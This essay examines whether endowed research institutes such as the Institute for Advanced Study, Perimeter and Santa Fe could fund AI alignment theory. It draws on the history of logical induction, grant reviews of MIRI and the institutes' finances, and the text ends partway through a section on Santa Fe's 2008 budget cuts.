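# Endowed institutes for pure theory as possible homes for AI alignment theory

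## What is alignment theory, and why is it hard to fund by project?

An endowed research institute draws much of its budget from an invested fund and supports scholars without requiring particular results from them. The best-known example is the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, where mathematicians and physicists have worked on these terms since the 1930s. AI alignment theory is a much younger and smaller field than pure mathematics, but in both, a researcher may think about a question for years and come away with nothing. Whether a similar institute would suit alignment theory depends on how the research proceeds and on what project grants, the usual alternative, require of researchers.

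### Alignment and its theory

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend and value. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that runs a grant fund for alignment research, similarly says that systems should "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". Part of the difficulty is stating the goals. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for working mathematicians, gives the example of a content recommender whose makers want it to benefit users but leave "benefit" undefined and measure time spent on the platform instead. Material that makes people angry or addicted then scores well because it holds their attention. Levine divides the making of an AI system into five stages (define the desired behaviour, measure it, train, test, deploy) and observes that machine-learning researchers often concentrate on training and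 testing. A gap in the definition may go unnoticed until the system is in use.

Alignment theory, also called conceptual alignment research, is work on the definitions, arguments and mathematics behind alignment. Its questions include what it would mean for a program to have a goal or a belief, and under what conditions a system would accept correction from its operators. Much other alignment research is experimental. Researchers train or prompt an existing model, measure what it does and compare methods, sometimes using frontier models, the most capable AI systems at the time. In agent foundations, one branch of alignment theory, researchers look for mathematical accounts of goals, beliefs and decisions in idealised agents. *Theory*, a catalogue page on the field, lists agent foundations with eight other strands, including attempts to prove that a safety procedure works given enough data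 and computing power. Each strand has between four and ten papers.

In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) observed that machine-learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual work, while experimental work had far more researchers, publications and prestige. A theorist applying for a grant in those years would therefore often have lacked the publication record that reviewers look for.

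Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, defines conceptual research more narrowly, as work on questions that neither experiment nor formal proof can settle, so that people have to rely on thinking about them. This excludes mathematics, because mathematicians have strong methods for judging one another's results. The wider sense, which includes mathematics, is more convenient here because a single piece of alignment theory often has both parts. For example, any competent logician can check the proofs in logical induction, but no proof can establish that its central definition is the right one or that it will help anyone build a safer system.

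### Logical induction, 2013 to 2016

Probability theory explains how to revise beliefs about the world when evidence comes in, but it does not allow uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who has not computed the digit might reasonably give it a one in ten chance of being a 7. But if it is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so this person ought to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In effect, the theory describes someone who has already done every possible calculation. No computer program is in that position, and an AI system that has to predict other programs, or its own later behaviour, would run into the problem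 constantly.

In January 2015 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed (abstract in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). According to Garrabrant and colleagues, it was "not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution", and researchers had fallen back on listing properties that a good reasoner should have.

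Garrabrant's dated account, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, starts in June 2013, before Garrabrant had any contact with MIRI, with an idea for combining probabilities that grew into a proposal for assigning them to mathematical statements. In December Garrabrant described the proposal to Abram Demski, an acquaintance from a local discussion group. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem, and had a better proposal. The two tried to prove a conjecture about Garrabrant's version, then decided it was bad and gave it up.

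After a visit to MIRI in August 2014, Garrabrant set their study group a new target, the Benford test. To pass, an algorithm must give the right long-run frequencies to statements whose truth looks random to any fast computation, such as claims about the first digit of an astronomically large number. After about six months of failed attempts, an algorithm passed in March 2015. Garrabrant described it as "really hacky and ugly", and its probability for a single statement did not obviously settle down over time, as it did with Demski's method. The next goal was to find one algorithm that passed the test and also settled down. In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant noticed that both properties were special cases of a single condition about gambling. Garrabrant and a colleague, Jessica Taylor, worked out the core of the proof that day, and tidying the theory took another six months.

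The *logical induction criterion* treats every mathematical sentence φ as a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the price at which anyone may buy or sell the share. A slow theorem-prover releases results over time, which rule out more and more combinations of true and false sentences. A trader is a program that plans purchases and sales each day, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all combinations not yet ruled out, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Prices satisfy the criterion when no such trader exploits them.

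If the prices of φ and of "not φ" add up to well under a dollar, a trader can buy both and collect a dollar without knowing what φ means. If a price swings for ever between low and high, a trader can buy at the bottom and sell at the top each time. Prices that no trader can exploit must therefore settle, and in the limit they must be consistent with one another. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a plain-language summary, gives the example of a mathematician like Ramanujan whose conjectures keep turning out to be true. The prices of new conjectures rise towards $1 well before proofs are available. The price of a claim that some remote, hard-to-predict digit of π is a 7 approaches about 10 cents.

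Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion. Their algorithm lists all possible traders, limits each one's losses with a budget, and combines them into a single trader, giving less weight to those later in the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which this combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ of a dollar, whichever mathematical statements turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, provided that trades vary continuously with prices. The daily gains (at most a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) always add up to less than one dollar, so neither the combined trader nor any trader within it can get rich.

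Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds its prices by brute-force search. Nobody can work out in general how long to wait for a good answer, because a computable bound on the time before a provable sentence's price comes close to $1 would also let a computer decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible. A user cannot make the algorithm concentrate on one conjecture. It also assigns probabilities without choosing actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) supplied a theory of choice for reasoners of this limited kind seven years later. Levine, writing ten years after the original paper, still introduces logical induction as one answer to a theoretical question.

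### How a project grant would have handled it

A project grant pays for work that the researcher has described beforehand in a proposal, with a question, a method, a timetable and a budget. Reviewers weigh the proposal against competing ones. Many grants then set milestones, which are results the researcher promises by a certain date and on which further funding depends. The researcher also writes reports, and submits them as evidence when applying for renewal as the money runs out. Some of these grants are large. For example, the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, has over £27 million and makes awards of up to £1 million, sometimes more.

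Suppose Garrabrant had applied for a grant with milestones in December 2013. The obvious milestone was a proof of the conjecture about the first proposal, but dropping it turned out to be the right decision. A grant from August 2014 would have named the Benford test as its milestone, and six months later there would have been no progress to report. The algorithm of March 2015 would have met that milestone, and a strict funder could have closed the project as a success with the important part still undone. Garrabrant began asking how to get both virtues at once, the question that led to the answer, only in the spring of 2015, and answered it less than a year later. Most of the research had gone into finding the right question, which is hard to promise by a set date.

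Yet a project grant did help pay for logical induction. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers after peer review. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein*, describes one award of $250,000 for a MIRI project on aligning superintelligence with human interests. The plan was to improve simple models of systems that do not resist correction, continue early work on agents that are part of their own environment, and study cooperation between agents. The phrase "logical induction" appears in neither the project summary nor the technical abstract. Kumar nevertheless reports it as the largest result of the programme so far, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge a grant from the same programme.

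Project grants can therefore support work like this, but the proposal was loosely worded. It promised to "improve", "continue" and "take initial steps", so a result that nobody had foreseen could count. The award also came late, when Garrabrant had been thinking about the problem for about two years. The Institute's grant reviewers approved a broad plan from Fallenstein, while MIRI took the risk of hiring Garrabrant, who had asked for a summer job in March 2015 and became a contractor instead.

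### What reviewers could see

Funders have good reasons to want milestones. Outsiders cannot easily tell a theorist who is close to a result from one who is lost, and both will ask for more time. Milestones let funders check for results on a set date and, if there are none, give the money to someone else. Funders need milestones even more when few outsiders can judge the work at all.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, ran into this difficulty in 2016 when it considered a grant to MIRI. It asked for five of MIRI's best recent results and had four technical advisers and eight outside academics review them. One staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. Reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper was a notable exception. Open Philanthropy described the output as roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate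 student might produce in one to three years. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead, adding that it was unlikely to still be supporting MIRI in two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

Logical induction was one of the five results. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality, so no outside academic saw it. One staff member and one adviser reviewed it from a presentation. The next year Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes Open Philanthropy's explanation, which cited a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation.

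The episode seems to me only partly evidence against outside review. A careful and expensive review undervalued the programme shortly before its best paper appeared, but the same process let the funder give less while it was in doubt and more when better evidence came in.

The later review also did not resolve the reviewers' other doubt, about relevance. The advisers largely agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Today's frontier models are deep-learning systems. A theorist with a permanent post and no renewal to apply for could disregard such a doubt for decades, rightly or wrongly.

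### Endowments, posts and discretion

Endowed institutes do without most of these checks. An endowment is a fund that an institution invests and keeps, spending only part of its value each year. That part, called the spending rate, is usually 4% to 5%, so a $100 million endowment supports a budget of $4 million to $5 million a year. A donor intends a spend-down fund to run out by a set date, so its yearly budget can be larger until then.

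Permanent faculty are researchers who hold their posts until retirement, and at some institutes they also choose the visitors. At the Institute for Advanced Study, a member is a visiting researcher whom the Institute supports for a limited stay, often a year. The Institute had 28 permanent faculty and about 200 members a year, according to a profile from around 2015 by the Science Philanthropy Alliance, which encourages donors to fund basic research. Director discretion is the power of an institute's head, or a research leader under the head, to hire and fund people without a project competition.

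Four organisations offer theorists some mixture of these things.

| Organisation | Founded | Subject | Main source of money | Usual length of post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton | 1930 | Mathematics, natural sciences, history, social science | Endowment income and gifts | Until retirement for permanent faculty; often a year for members |
| Perimeter Institute, Waterloo, Ontario | 1999 | Theoretical physics | Canadian and Ontario governments, with private gifts | Long-term for faculty; about three years for postdoctoral researchers |
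| Santa Fe Institute, New Mexico | 1984 | Complex systems | Private gifts and research grants | Renewable terms for resident faculty; up to three years for postdoctoral researchers |
| Simons Foundation, New York | 1994 | Mathematics and basic science | Endowment from the Simons family | Often five years for grants to individuals; fixed-term and long-term posts in-house |

Unlike the others, the Simons Foundation is mainly a grant-maker that supports researchers at universities, but it also employs scientists at its in-house Flatiron Institute.

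The case for copying endowed theory institutes rests on their lasting money, long appointments, and discretion over people and topics. Lasting money would make an institute less dependent on funders' decisions, such as Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision about MIRI. A long appointment would cover a period like the two years before Garrabrant had a clear goal. Discretion allows an institute to support someone who cannot yet write a convincing proposal. These features need separate tests because an organisation can have one without the others. In 2016 MIRI was free to choose its staff and problems, but according to Open Philanthropy it had a budget of about $2 million a year and reserves for little more than one year.

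## How does the Institute for Advanced Study pay for work with no deliverables?

The Institute for Advanced Study has large financial reserves, unlike MIRI in 2016. In June 2025 its endowment was worth more than thirteen times its annual costs. The Institute built this endowment over 95 years, starting from a gift with unusually few conditions.

### The founding gift

In 1929 Louis Bamberger and his sister, Caroline Bamberger Fuld, sold their department store in Newark, New Jersey, to Macy's and looked for a cause to fund. According to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Carrie Bamberger Frank Fuld*, they meant to found a Jewish medical college near Newark until Abraham Flexner, an education reformer, helped change their minds. In 1930 they gave $5 million for an institute of pure scholarship, with Flexner as its first director. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Endowment Soars — Along With Minds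 — at Renowned Institute* (2007) puts their total giving at $16 million, or about $200 million in 2007 prices.

The founders set out their terms in a letter to the first trustees, reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Organization and Purpose* (1930). They wanted the staff to have "the utmost liberty of action" in research, and they asked the trustees never to accept an outside gift that would change the fundamental aim. They left the trustees free to depart from the details as conditions changed. The 1930 plan was for a small graduate university in or near Newark that awarded doctorates, but the trustees departed from it, and the Institute settled in Princeton and grants no degrees.

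At the organisation meeting, Flexner told the trustees that low pay drove American professors to write unnecessary textbooks and do other hack work. He wanted a small faculty without money worries, and hoped the trustees would feel "under absolutely no pressure to act" while the Institute looked for people. The first unit, a school of mathematics, opened in October 1933 in rooms on loan from Princeton University, "with an entire lack of ceremony", as the Princeton Alumni Weekly reported. Albert Einstein was already on the faculty but had not yet arrived.

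### Flexner's case for useless knowledge

In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), Flexner recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman chose Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi had supplied only the last technical detail, and that the credit belonged to James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the mathematics of electromagnetism in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected electromagnetic waves in 1887 and 1888. Flexner said that neither man had given any thought to how his work might be used.

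Flexner used cases like this to argue that an institution should find able people and leave them alone. He reasoned that most of the discoveries that ended up benefiting people came from researchers following their curiosity. Nobody could have known beforehand which inquiries would prove useful, so administrators cannot steer researchers towards them. Flexner admitted that his policy would free "some harmless cranks" and waste some money, but thought the gains far larger. He also held that knowledge needs no practical justification, a claim that no list of inventions could prove or refute.

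Several of the examples are good. Mathematicians developed group theory, the algebra of symmetry, with no application in mind, and it became the basis of the quantum theory that explains the light atoms give off. Einstein's 1924 and 1925 papers on an idealised gas near absolute zero seemed to have no practical significance until the physicist Fritz London used them to explain why very cold liquid helium flows so easily. As a medical student, Paul Ehrlich neglected dissection to play with coloured dyes under a microscope, and hospitals later used the stains he developed to examine blood.

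Some of Flexner's other examples do not fit so well. He wrote that Michael Faraday was at no time interested in utility, but Faraday advised Britain's lighthouse authority for almost thirty years. The theory of probability began with mathematicians trying to make sense of gambling, which is a practical aim. Workmen at a French factory discovered a better way of spinning rayon by accident, when the water supply stopped and they noticed that the process ran better without it. Flexner also wrote that Louis Pasteur and other bacteriologists could never have got their results if they had thought about use, but a few paragraphs later he praised Pasteur for working on diseased grapevines and the brewing of beer, and for drawing far-reaching theory from both.

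Flexner did see part of this difficulty. Insulin and the syphilis drug Salvarsan both came from deliberate searches for a treatment, and Flexner argued that the searchers succeeded because they could draw on "useless" knowledge that others had built up. This claim is weaker and more plausible than the one he made to Eastman. It treats pure research as one necessary ingredient and leaves room for practical problems to suggest good theory.

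Flexner's essay also collects only successes. He did not count the curious inquiries that led nowhere, or compare such inquiries with research that had a practical aim. The scientists he described did not need an endowed institute either. Hertz worked in another physicist's laboratory, Faraday was at the Royal Institution in London, and Ehrlich had a professor who was willing to let him fool about. Their stories support letting researchers choose their own questions more than they support any one way of paying for it. More than twenty years also passed between Maxwell's calculations and Hertz's experiments. An institute with a permanent endowment can wait that long, but such a delay would be a serious problem for alignment theory if very capable AI systems arrive sooner.

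### Permanent faculty and visiting members

The Institute gives two groups, permanent faculty and members, the freedom to work undisturbed, but on very different terms. The permanent faculty have no teaching duties. In 2020 there were 25 of them across four schools (mathematics, natural sciences, historical studies and social science), according to the Institute's *Spotlight 2020–21*. The permanent faculty of each school choose its members, who stay for anything from one term to several years.

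Members are chosen by competition, with more than 1,500 people applying each year and about one in six succeeding. The faculty judge whether a stay is likely to produce work of "significance and originality", which is a forecast about the applicant rather than a milestone. Applicants range from recent PhDs to professors on sabbatical, and the length of stay varies accordingly. *Space for Discovery* (2026), the Institute for Advanced Study's report for donors, mentions Catherine Pfaff, an assistant professor at Queen's University in Ontario who spent one year in the School of Mathematics, and Giovanni Maria Tomaselli, a physicist from Amsterdam whose membership runs from 2024 to 2028.

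Short stays compensate for the slow turnover in permanent posts. If each of 25 professors served for 30 years, the Institute would make fewer than one new appointment a year. About 200 fellowships a year bring in far more people, including some who work on subjects that no permanent professor covers. The School of Mathematics also uses visits to assemble temporary groups, which lets it take up a subject without hiring anyone in it for life. Geordie Williamson, visiting from the University of Sydney, led a special year on representation theory in 2020–21, and the 2024–25 special year was on combinatorics.

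Visitors also meet people they would not have thought to contact. Gianmarco Caldini, a visiting graduate student in 2024, was following up a footnote in which the mathematicians Frederick Almgren and William Browder promised a proof that never appeared. Caldini's landlady made an introduction to a neighbour, who turned out to be Browder. They recovered decades-old notes and, with Camillo De Lellis, a permanent professor and Caldini's mentor, produced a new proof. The Institute for Advanced Study picked this story to please its donors, so it is poor evidence of a typical visit. But the visit brought together a newcomer, a permanent professor and a retired expert in the same town, which a project grant to any one of them would not have done.

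Just as important, the Institute does not have to judge whether a member's year was well spent. Most members go back to a university or move to another one, and the university decides whether to hire or promote them. The Institute paid $14.1 million in stipends in the year to June 2025, or roughly $70,000 per fellowship, so a year that produces nothing is a small loss. A permanent professor who runs out of ideas is a much larger loss, and the Institute appoints very few. The arrangement relies on universities to train and screen applicants and to employ members afterwards. Hundreds of mathematics departments do this, but hardly any departments do it for alignment theory.

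### The accounts for 2025

In the year to 30 June 2025, the Institute for Advanced Study drew $61.9 million from its endowment, which covered about two thirds of its $92.7 million operating costs, according to its *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* (2025). The endowment stood at $1,262.7 million at the end of that year and consisted of about 140 separate funds. The trustees set the spending rate each year. For 2025 they budgeted 4.84%, and the actual rate was 5.12%.

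About $15 million more came from private gifts and grants that did not go into the endowment. Rents and meals brought in $5.8 million, and government grants $5.3 million. The cash shortfall is smaller than the remaining gap because the costs include $8.7 million of depreciation, an allowance for ageing buildings and equipment that requires no payment that year.

The School of Mathematics spent $14.7 million, nearly all of it on people and facilities. It spent $5.0 million on stipends, $4.7 million on salaries, and $1.8 million on employee benefits and payroll taxes. Most of the rest covered the school's share of building and computing costs, and about $650,000 went to conferences and travel. Like mathematics, most alignment theory would not need laboratories.

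The four schools spent $45.8 million, about half of the total. The rest, a slightly larger sum, went to administration ($29.0 million), housing and dining ($11.5 million, half of which scholars and other users paid back), libraries and a new centre for collaborative research. Administration was unusually expensive in 2025, up from $18.7 million in 2024, with most of the increase in employee benefits. But even in 2024 the schools accounted for only 55% of costs. A budget for a similar institute based only on its theorists' salaries would be far too low.

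Government grants covered less than 6% of the Institute's costs. Its donors include the US National Science Foundation and Department of Energy. Many such grants carry conditions, and the Institute counts the money as income only as it meets them. A small part of its work is therefore funded on terms like those of an ordinary research grant.

### Gifts and markets since 2020

Five years earlier the endowment was much smaller, at $784.4 million, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Financial Statements* (2020). The trustees had budgeted a spending rate of 6.64% for that year, and the actual rate was 5.97%, well above the usual 4% to 5%. They drew $53.9 million against costs of $69.1 million, so the Institute relied on its endowment more heavily than it does now. The Institute's *Notes to Financial Statements* (2022) and *June 30, 2023 Audited Financial Statements* (2023) give figures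 for the years between.

| Year to 30 June | Investment return ($m) | Gifts to endowment ($m) | Drawn for spending ($m) | Value at end of year ($m) | Actual spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 53.9 | 784.4 | 5.97% |
| 2021 | 344.1 | 34.9 | 38.0 | 1,125.3 | 5.20% |
| 2022 | 13.4 | 22.4 | 33.8 | 1,127.3 | 4.02% |
| 2023 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 50.1 | 1,125.0 | 4.62% |
| 2024 | 78.5 | 35.8 | 48.7 | 1,190.7 | 4.44% |
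| 2025 | 88.0 | 46.0 | 61.9 | 1,262.7 | 5.12% |

The endowment grew by 61% between June 2020 and June 2025, mostly because of a single year. In the year to June 2021, the investments returned $344.1 million, or 44% of the fund's value at the start of that year. This was more than they returned in the other four years combined, and the trustees could not have planned on it.

From June 2021 to June 2025 the endowment earned $200.6 million and the Institute drew $194.5 million. Gifts added another $131.3 million, which accounts for nearly all of the fund's $137 million growth. Its value still rose by only 12%, less than American consumer prices did. An endowment can cover the gap when returns fall short of spending, as they did in 2020, 2022 and 2023, but this one has needed a steady supply of gifts to grow.

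Raising that money is hard because the Institute promises no particular results and has no graduates to ask for donations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that its endowment had been declining in the early 2000s, after about three decades without a major fundraising campaign, and that foundations looking for specific results were seldom interested. Peter Goddard, a physicist who became director in 2004, did not try to persuade them, saying "if they don't understand the point already, people won't get it." The Institute turned instead to people with doctorates who had made fortunes in business. Private gifts rose from $13.2 million in 2002 to $46.4 million in 2006, and two trustees gave more than $35 million of the 2006 total.

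The trustees who gave included Charles Simonyi, who had developed Word and Excel at Microsoft, and James Simons, a mathematician and former member who had become a billionaire investor and who co-founded the Simons Foundation. The Institute has largely avoided the judgement of grant reviewers, but it still relies heavily on a few very rich people continuing to believe in it. Four donors supplied 44% of its income from contributions in 2024, and four donors supplied 31% in 2025.

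### Restricted funds

Many of those donors give restricted funds, which the Institute may use only for a purpose the donor has stated, such as a professorship in a given subject. Often the donor also requires the Institute to keep the original gift permanently and spend only the earnings. New Jersey law lets the trustees decide how much it is prudent to spend from such a fund each year, but they must respect the donor's intent. The trustees can also earmark unrestricted money, as they had done with $211.7 million by June 2025, and they can later reverse their own earmarks but not a donor's restrictions.

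The Institute for Advanced Study describes several recent gifts in its report for donors. John Overdeck, who chairs the board of trustees, paid for a professorship in the theory of computing, which Irit Dveer Dinur now holds. Another gift supports a membership in the School of Social Science for three years, and others are paying for a larger library and the centre for collaborative research. None of these gifts pays for a particular result. Dinur may work on any problem in the theory of computing, even one that turns out to be hopeless. Overdeck's gift ensures that the Institute will have a professor in that subject, whatever later trustees think of it.

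Restrictions of this sort now cover most of the endowment. The restricted share rose from 58% in June 2020 to 64.5% in June 2025, because donors attached restrictions to about 94% of the money they added in those five years. The unrestricted part has shrunk since 2021, from $457.4 million to $448.2 million, partly because the trustees spend it faster. In 2025 they spent 7.4% of the unrestricted money they had at the start of the year, but only 3.9% of the restricted money.

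The Institute's trustees use the unrestricted part of its endowment to absorb financial shocks. Between 2020 and 2025, the yearly draw on restricted funds stayed between $22 million and $29 million, while the draw on unrestricted funds ranged from $11.6 million to $33.2 million. Unrestricted money lets the trustees cover an expensive year or back a new idea, but donors seldom give it.

Restrictions can also keep an institute from spending money where it would most like to. In its 2025 accounts, the Institute for Advanced Study lists $85.8 million restricted to the School of Social Science, about fifteen times what that school spends in a year, and $48.0 million restricted to the School of Mathematics, a little over three times its yearly spending. Both figures exclude $406.1 million of permanent gifts, which the accounts do not divide by school. If the trustees came to believe that mathematics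 had better prospects, they could not simply move the social science money to it.

Some donors give only if the Institute meets certain conditions. In the financial year 2011 the Institute received two pledges totalling $100 million for its endowment, on condition that it raise another $100 million from other donors by June 2015. It succeeded, and the last payment arrived in the year to June 2020. The Simons Foundation attached a similar condition to a $10 million pledge for a centre for systems biology. These conditions are milestones of a kind, with a sum and sometimes a date, but the director and the fundraisers have to meet them, not the scholars.

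An individual scholar at the Institute therefore has almost complete freedom. No donor can stop paying a mathematician because a conjecture turned out to be false. The Institute itself has much less freedom, because endowment money that the trustees could legally spend on anything covered only about 36% of its costs in 2025. Most of the rest came from money whose purpose outsiders had set or that the Institute had to raise again. The founders' rule against gifts that change the Institute's fundamental aim still lets donors choose purposes within that aim, such as a chair in the theory of computing.

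Mathematicians have reason to accept an endowment restricted to one broad area of mathematics, because such areas seldom become obsolete. The risk is greater in a young field. If a donor endowed a chair in agent foundations today, its holder could work on any problem in that subject. But if alignment theorists later concluded that agent foundations was a mistaken approach, the trustees would have to keep funding it unless the donor or a court agreed to a change.

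## What do the funders of Perimeter, Santa Fe and Simons researchers ask in return?

At the Institute for Advanced Study, trustees and fundraisers handle donors' conditions so that the scholars do not have to. Perimeter, the Santa Fe Institute and the Simons Foundation all accept or set some kind of target, though they also have a reputation for leaving theorists alone. Perimeter sends an Ontario minister counts of its papers and citations, Santa Fe expects its professors to help apply for grants, and the Simons Foundation asks some of its grantees for measurable goals. How much these demands affect research depends on who has to meet them and what that person stands to lose.

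### Perimeter's government money

Mike Lazaridis, who made a fortune from the BlackBerry phone, founded Perimeter in 1999 with a gift of C$100 million. Several years later its operating funds were running out. Ontario promised C$50 million in its 2006 budget, Lazaridis committed another C$50 million, and the federal government then matched them, according to Research Money, a newsletter on Canadian science policy. Howard Burton, then Perimeter's executive director, called the public money a "re-seeding" and expected it to raise the yearly budget to about C$20 million.

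Perimeter was putting private donations into an endowment, by then worth about C$175 million, and planned to pay its running costs from public grants. At a spending rate of 5%, the endowment would have produced about C$8.75 million a year, less than half of the new budget, so Perimeter could not meet its new costs for long unless the governments kept paying. The federal government looked at the evidence before making its grant. Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, a public research funder, had commissioned an outside five-year review of Perimeter, which was very favourable, and Burton gave the review most of the credit for the grant.

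Governments are still the Perimeter Institute's largest source of income. In the eight months to March 2025 they contributed more than C$13.7 million, while private donations and research grants together provided C$8.6 million, according to the financial summary published with the institute's annual report. Operating costs were C$24.9 million, with a little over half spent directly on research and 13% on outreach to schools and the public.

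Most of the Perimeter Institute's public money comes from two agreements, which it announced as C$36 million over three years from Ontario and C$34.4 million over five years from the federal government. Ontario's agreement runs until 2027 and the federal one until 2029. Together they provide about C$19 million a year, or half of Perimeter's costs at the 2024–25 rate. Ontario pays nearly two thirds of this, so Perimeter has to secure about a third of its budget again in 2027.

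Perimeter has changed its financial year to match that of its government funders. For most of its history the year ended on 31 July. It now ends on 31 March, so Perimeter no longer has to prepare two sets of reports. The change does not affect research, except that in the first year under the new system Perimeter had only eight months to meet targets meant for twelve.

### Targets for an institute and targets for a physicist

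In Perimeter Institute's *2024/25 Annual Report Supplement*, executive director Marcela Carena reports to the Ontario minister responsible for universities. The supplement groups the institute's work under eight objectives. The first is "moonshot research" that advances knowledge, encourages new technology and creates economic opportunities, and the last is to "demonstrate excellent return on investment". The others include training, partnerships with Canadian universities, public outreach, and equity and inclusion.

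Much of the evidence is numerical. Perimeter's researchers produced 457 papers in the eight months, and 8,860 since the institute opened, which other papers have cited 521,445 times. They hosted 195 talks, and the institute's YouTube videos had 5.6 million views. Perimeter also lists technology companies that its former researchers have founded or joined, such as the quantum computing firm Xanadu. The governments had asked for benefits of this kind. Ontario stressed commercialisation, skilled workers and business opportunities when it announced its grant. None of the objectives requires anyone to solve a particular physics problem by a certain date.

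One of the Perimeter Institute's performance indicators is the number of papers that reach 500 citations. Perimeter missed this target in 2024–25, blamed the short year, and expects to meet it in future years of normal length. A paper usually needs years to collect 500 citations, so a physicist can do little to change the figure in the year it is reported. The count mostly reflects old work, some of it by people who may have left. Papers in crowded subjects also reach 500 citations more easily. An institute for agent foundations, a field in which few people write papers, would probably miss the target however good its work was.

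Perimeter assesses individual researchers by what they have done rather than what they promised to do. Every faculty member sends the executive director a yearly report on their research. Managers track publications and citations, junior faculty are reviewed midway through their first appointment, and a committee of outside scientists examines appointments and promotions to tenure. A junior professor with nothing to show at the review could lose the post, but tenure normally protects a professor from being dismissed for having nothing to report.

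Postdoctoral researchers have less protection. Perimeter's page for donors says it had 1,306 applicants for its latest 15 postdoctoral places, which typically last three years. Postdocs choose their own research, and Perimeter records where they go next. They need to publish mainly because universities will look at their papers when hiring, whether or not Perimeter asked for any.

Perimeter's publication targets could still put pressure on a tenured professor, but the pressure on any one person is probably weak. Perimeter has 27 full-time research faculty, 20 associate faculty shared with universities, 70 postdoctoral researchers and 78 doctoral students. If one professor published nothing for five years, the total number of papers would hardly change. An alignment institute that took government money on Perimeter's terms would start with about ten theorists. One professor would be a tenth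 of that staff, and if he or she stopped publishing, the director might have to explain the drop to the minister.

Some of Perimeter's faculty also hold ordinary project grants. Beni Yoshida and Sisi Zhou won C$660,000 over three years from a Canadian programme in applied quantum computing, and Alex May won C$484,500 over two years for an international collaboration on quantum science. Unlike researchers whose salaries depend on grants, nobody at Perimeter has to win these to be paid. But they make extra money easiest to find in the part of theoretical physics with the clearest commercial use.

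### Santa Fe's five-year terms

The Santa Fe Institute has no tenure. In 2013 it advertised resident faculty posts with five-year terms and "the potential for one renewal" (forwarded by Wigderson, 2013, in *Faculty Opening at Santa Fe Institute*). Its 2025 advertisement mentions "renewals" in the plural and sets no limit (reposted by amahury in *Resident Faculty Search at the Santa Fe Institute*). Some professors have stayed for more than ten years. The physicist Geoffrey West was running the institute in 2008 and was still on the payroll in 2024. Cris Moore, who sent out the 2013 notice, was also still on the payroll in 2024.

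Santa Fe professors have no formal teaching, and the institute gives them money for travel, visitors and meetings. In return, the institute asks them in both advertisements to take part in "proposal development", which means applying for funds. Teaching and applying for funds take most of a university scientist's time, so a Santa Fe professor is spared the first and part of the second. Because the term is five years, someone reviews the professor's work several times in a career, although neither advertisement requires a promised result.

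The Santa Fe Institute's resident group is small, with an average of about 12 faculty and 17 postdoctoral researchers, according to the job notice *Complexity Postdoctoral Fellowship (multiple positions) at Santa Fe Institute* on appliedeconjobs. The institute also has about 1,000 visitors a year and more than 100 external faculty, who work at more than 70 other institutions and come to Santa Fe for meetings and joint projects. Ten external faculty joined in 2025, including the biologist Carl Bergstrom of the University of Washington and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, according to the institute's announcement, *SFI welcomes new 2025 External Professors* (2025).

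This arrangement is cheap for Santa Fe and spreads the risk. If an external professor spends two years on an idea about complex systems that comes to nothing, a university or company still pays the salary. The Institute for Advanced Study also relies on universities to employ its members after they leave, but Santa Fe relies on them to employ most of its faculty all the time.

At the Santa Fe Institute, postdoctoral researchers' freedom depends on how they are funded. Complexity fellows have up to three years to follow their own interests. Programme fellows, the institute explains, stay for one to three years on a grant that a faculty member has won from a body such as the US National Science Foundation or NASA, and they work on that grant's objectives.

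### Santa Fe's irregular gifts

In 2008, about two thirds of Santa Fe's income came from private sources and the rest from government grants. When the stock market crashed that autumn, West, then the director, froze all staff salaries, put off renovating a conference room and renegotiated the fees paid to visitors and speakers. The journalist Bob Grant reported in *Santa Fe Institute hits hard times* that the budget was in no immediate danger. West expected donations to fall and wanted to cut early, while the institute was "still relatively comfortable". The institute planned to keep scientific activity at about the same level, so the first cuts affected staff and visitors.

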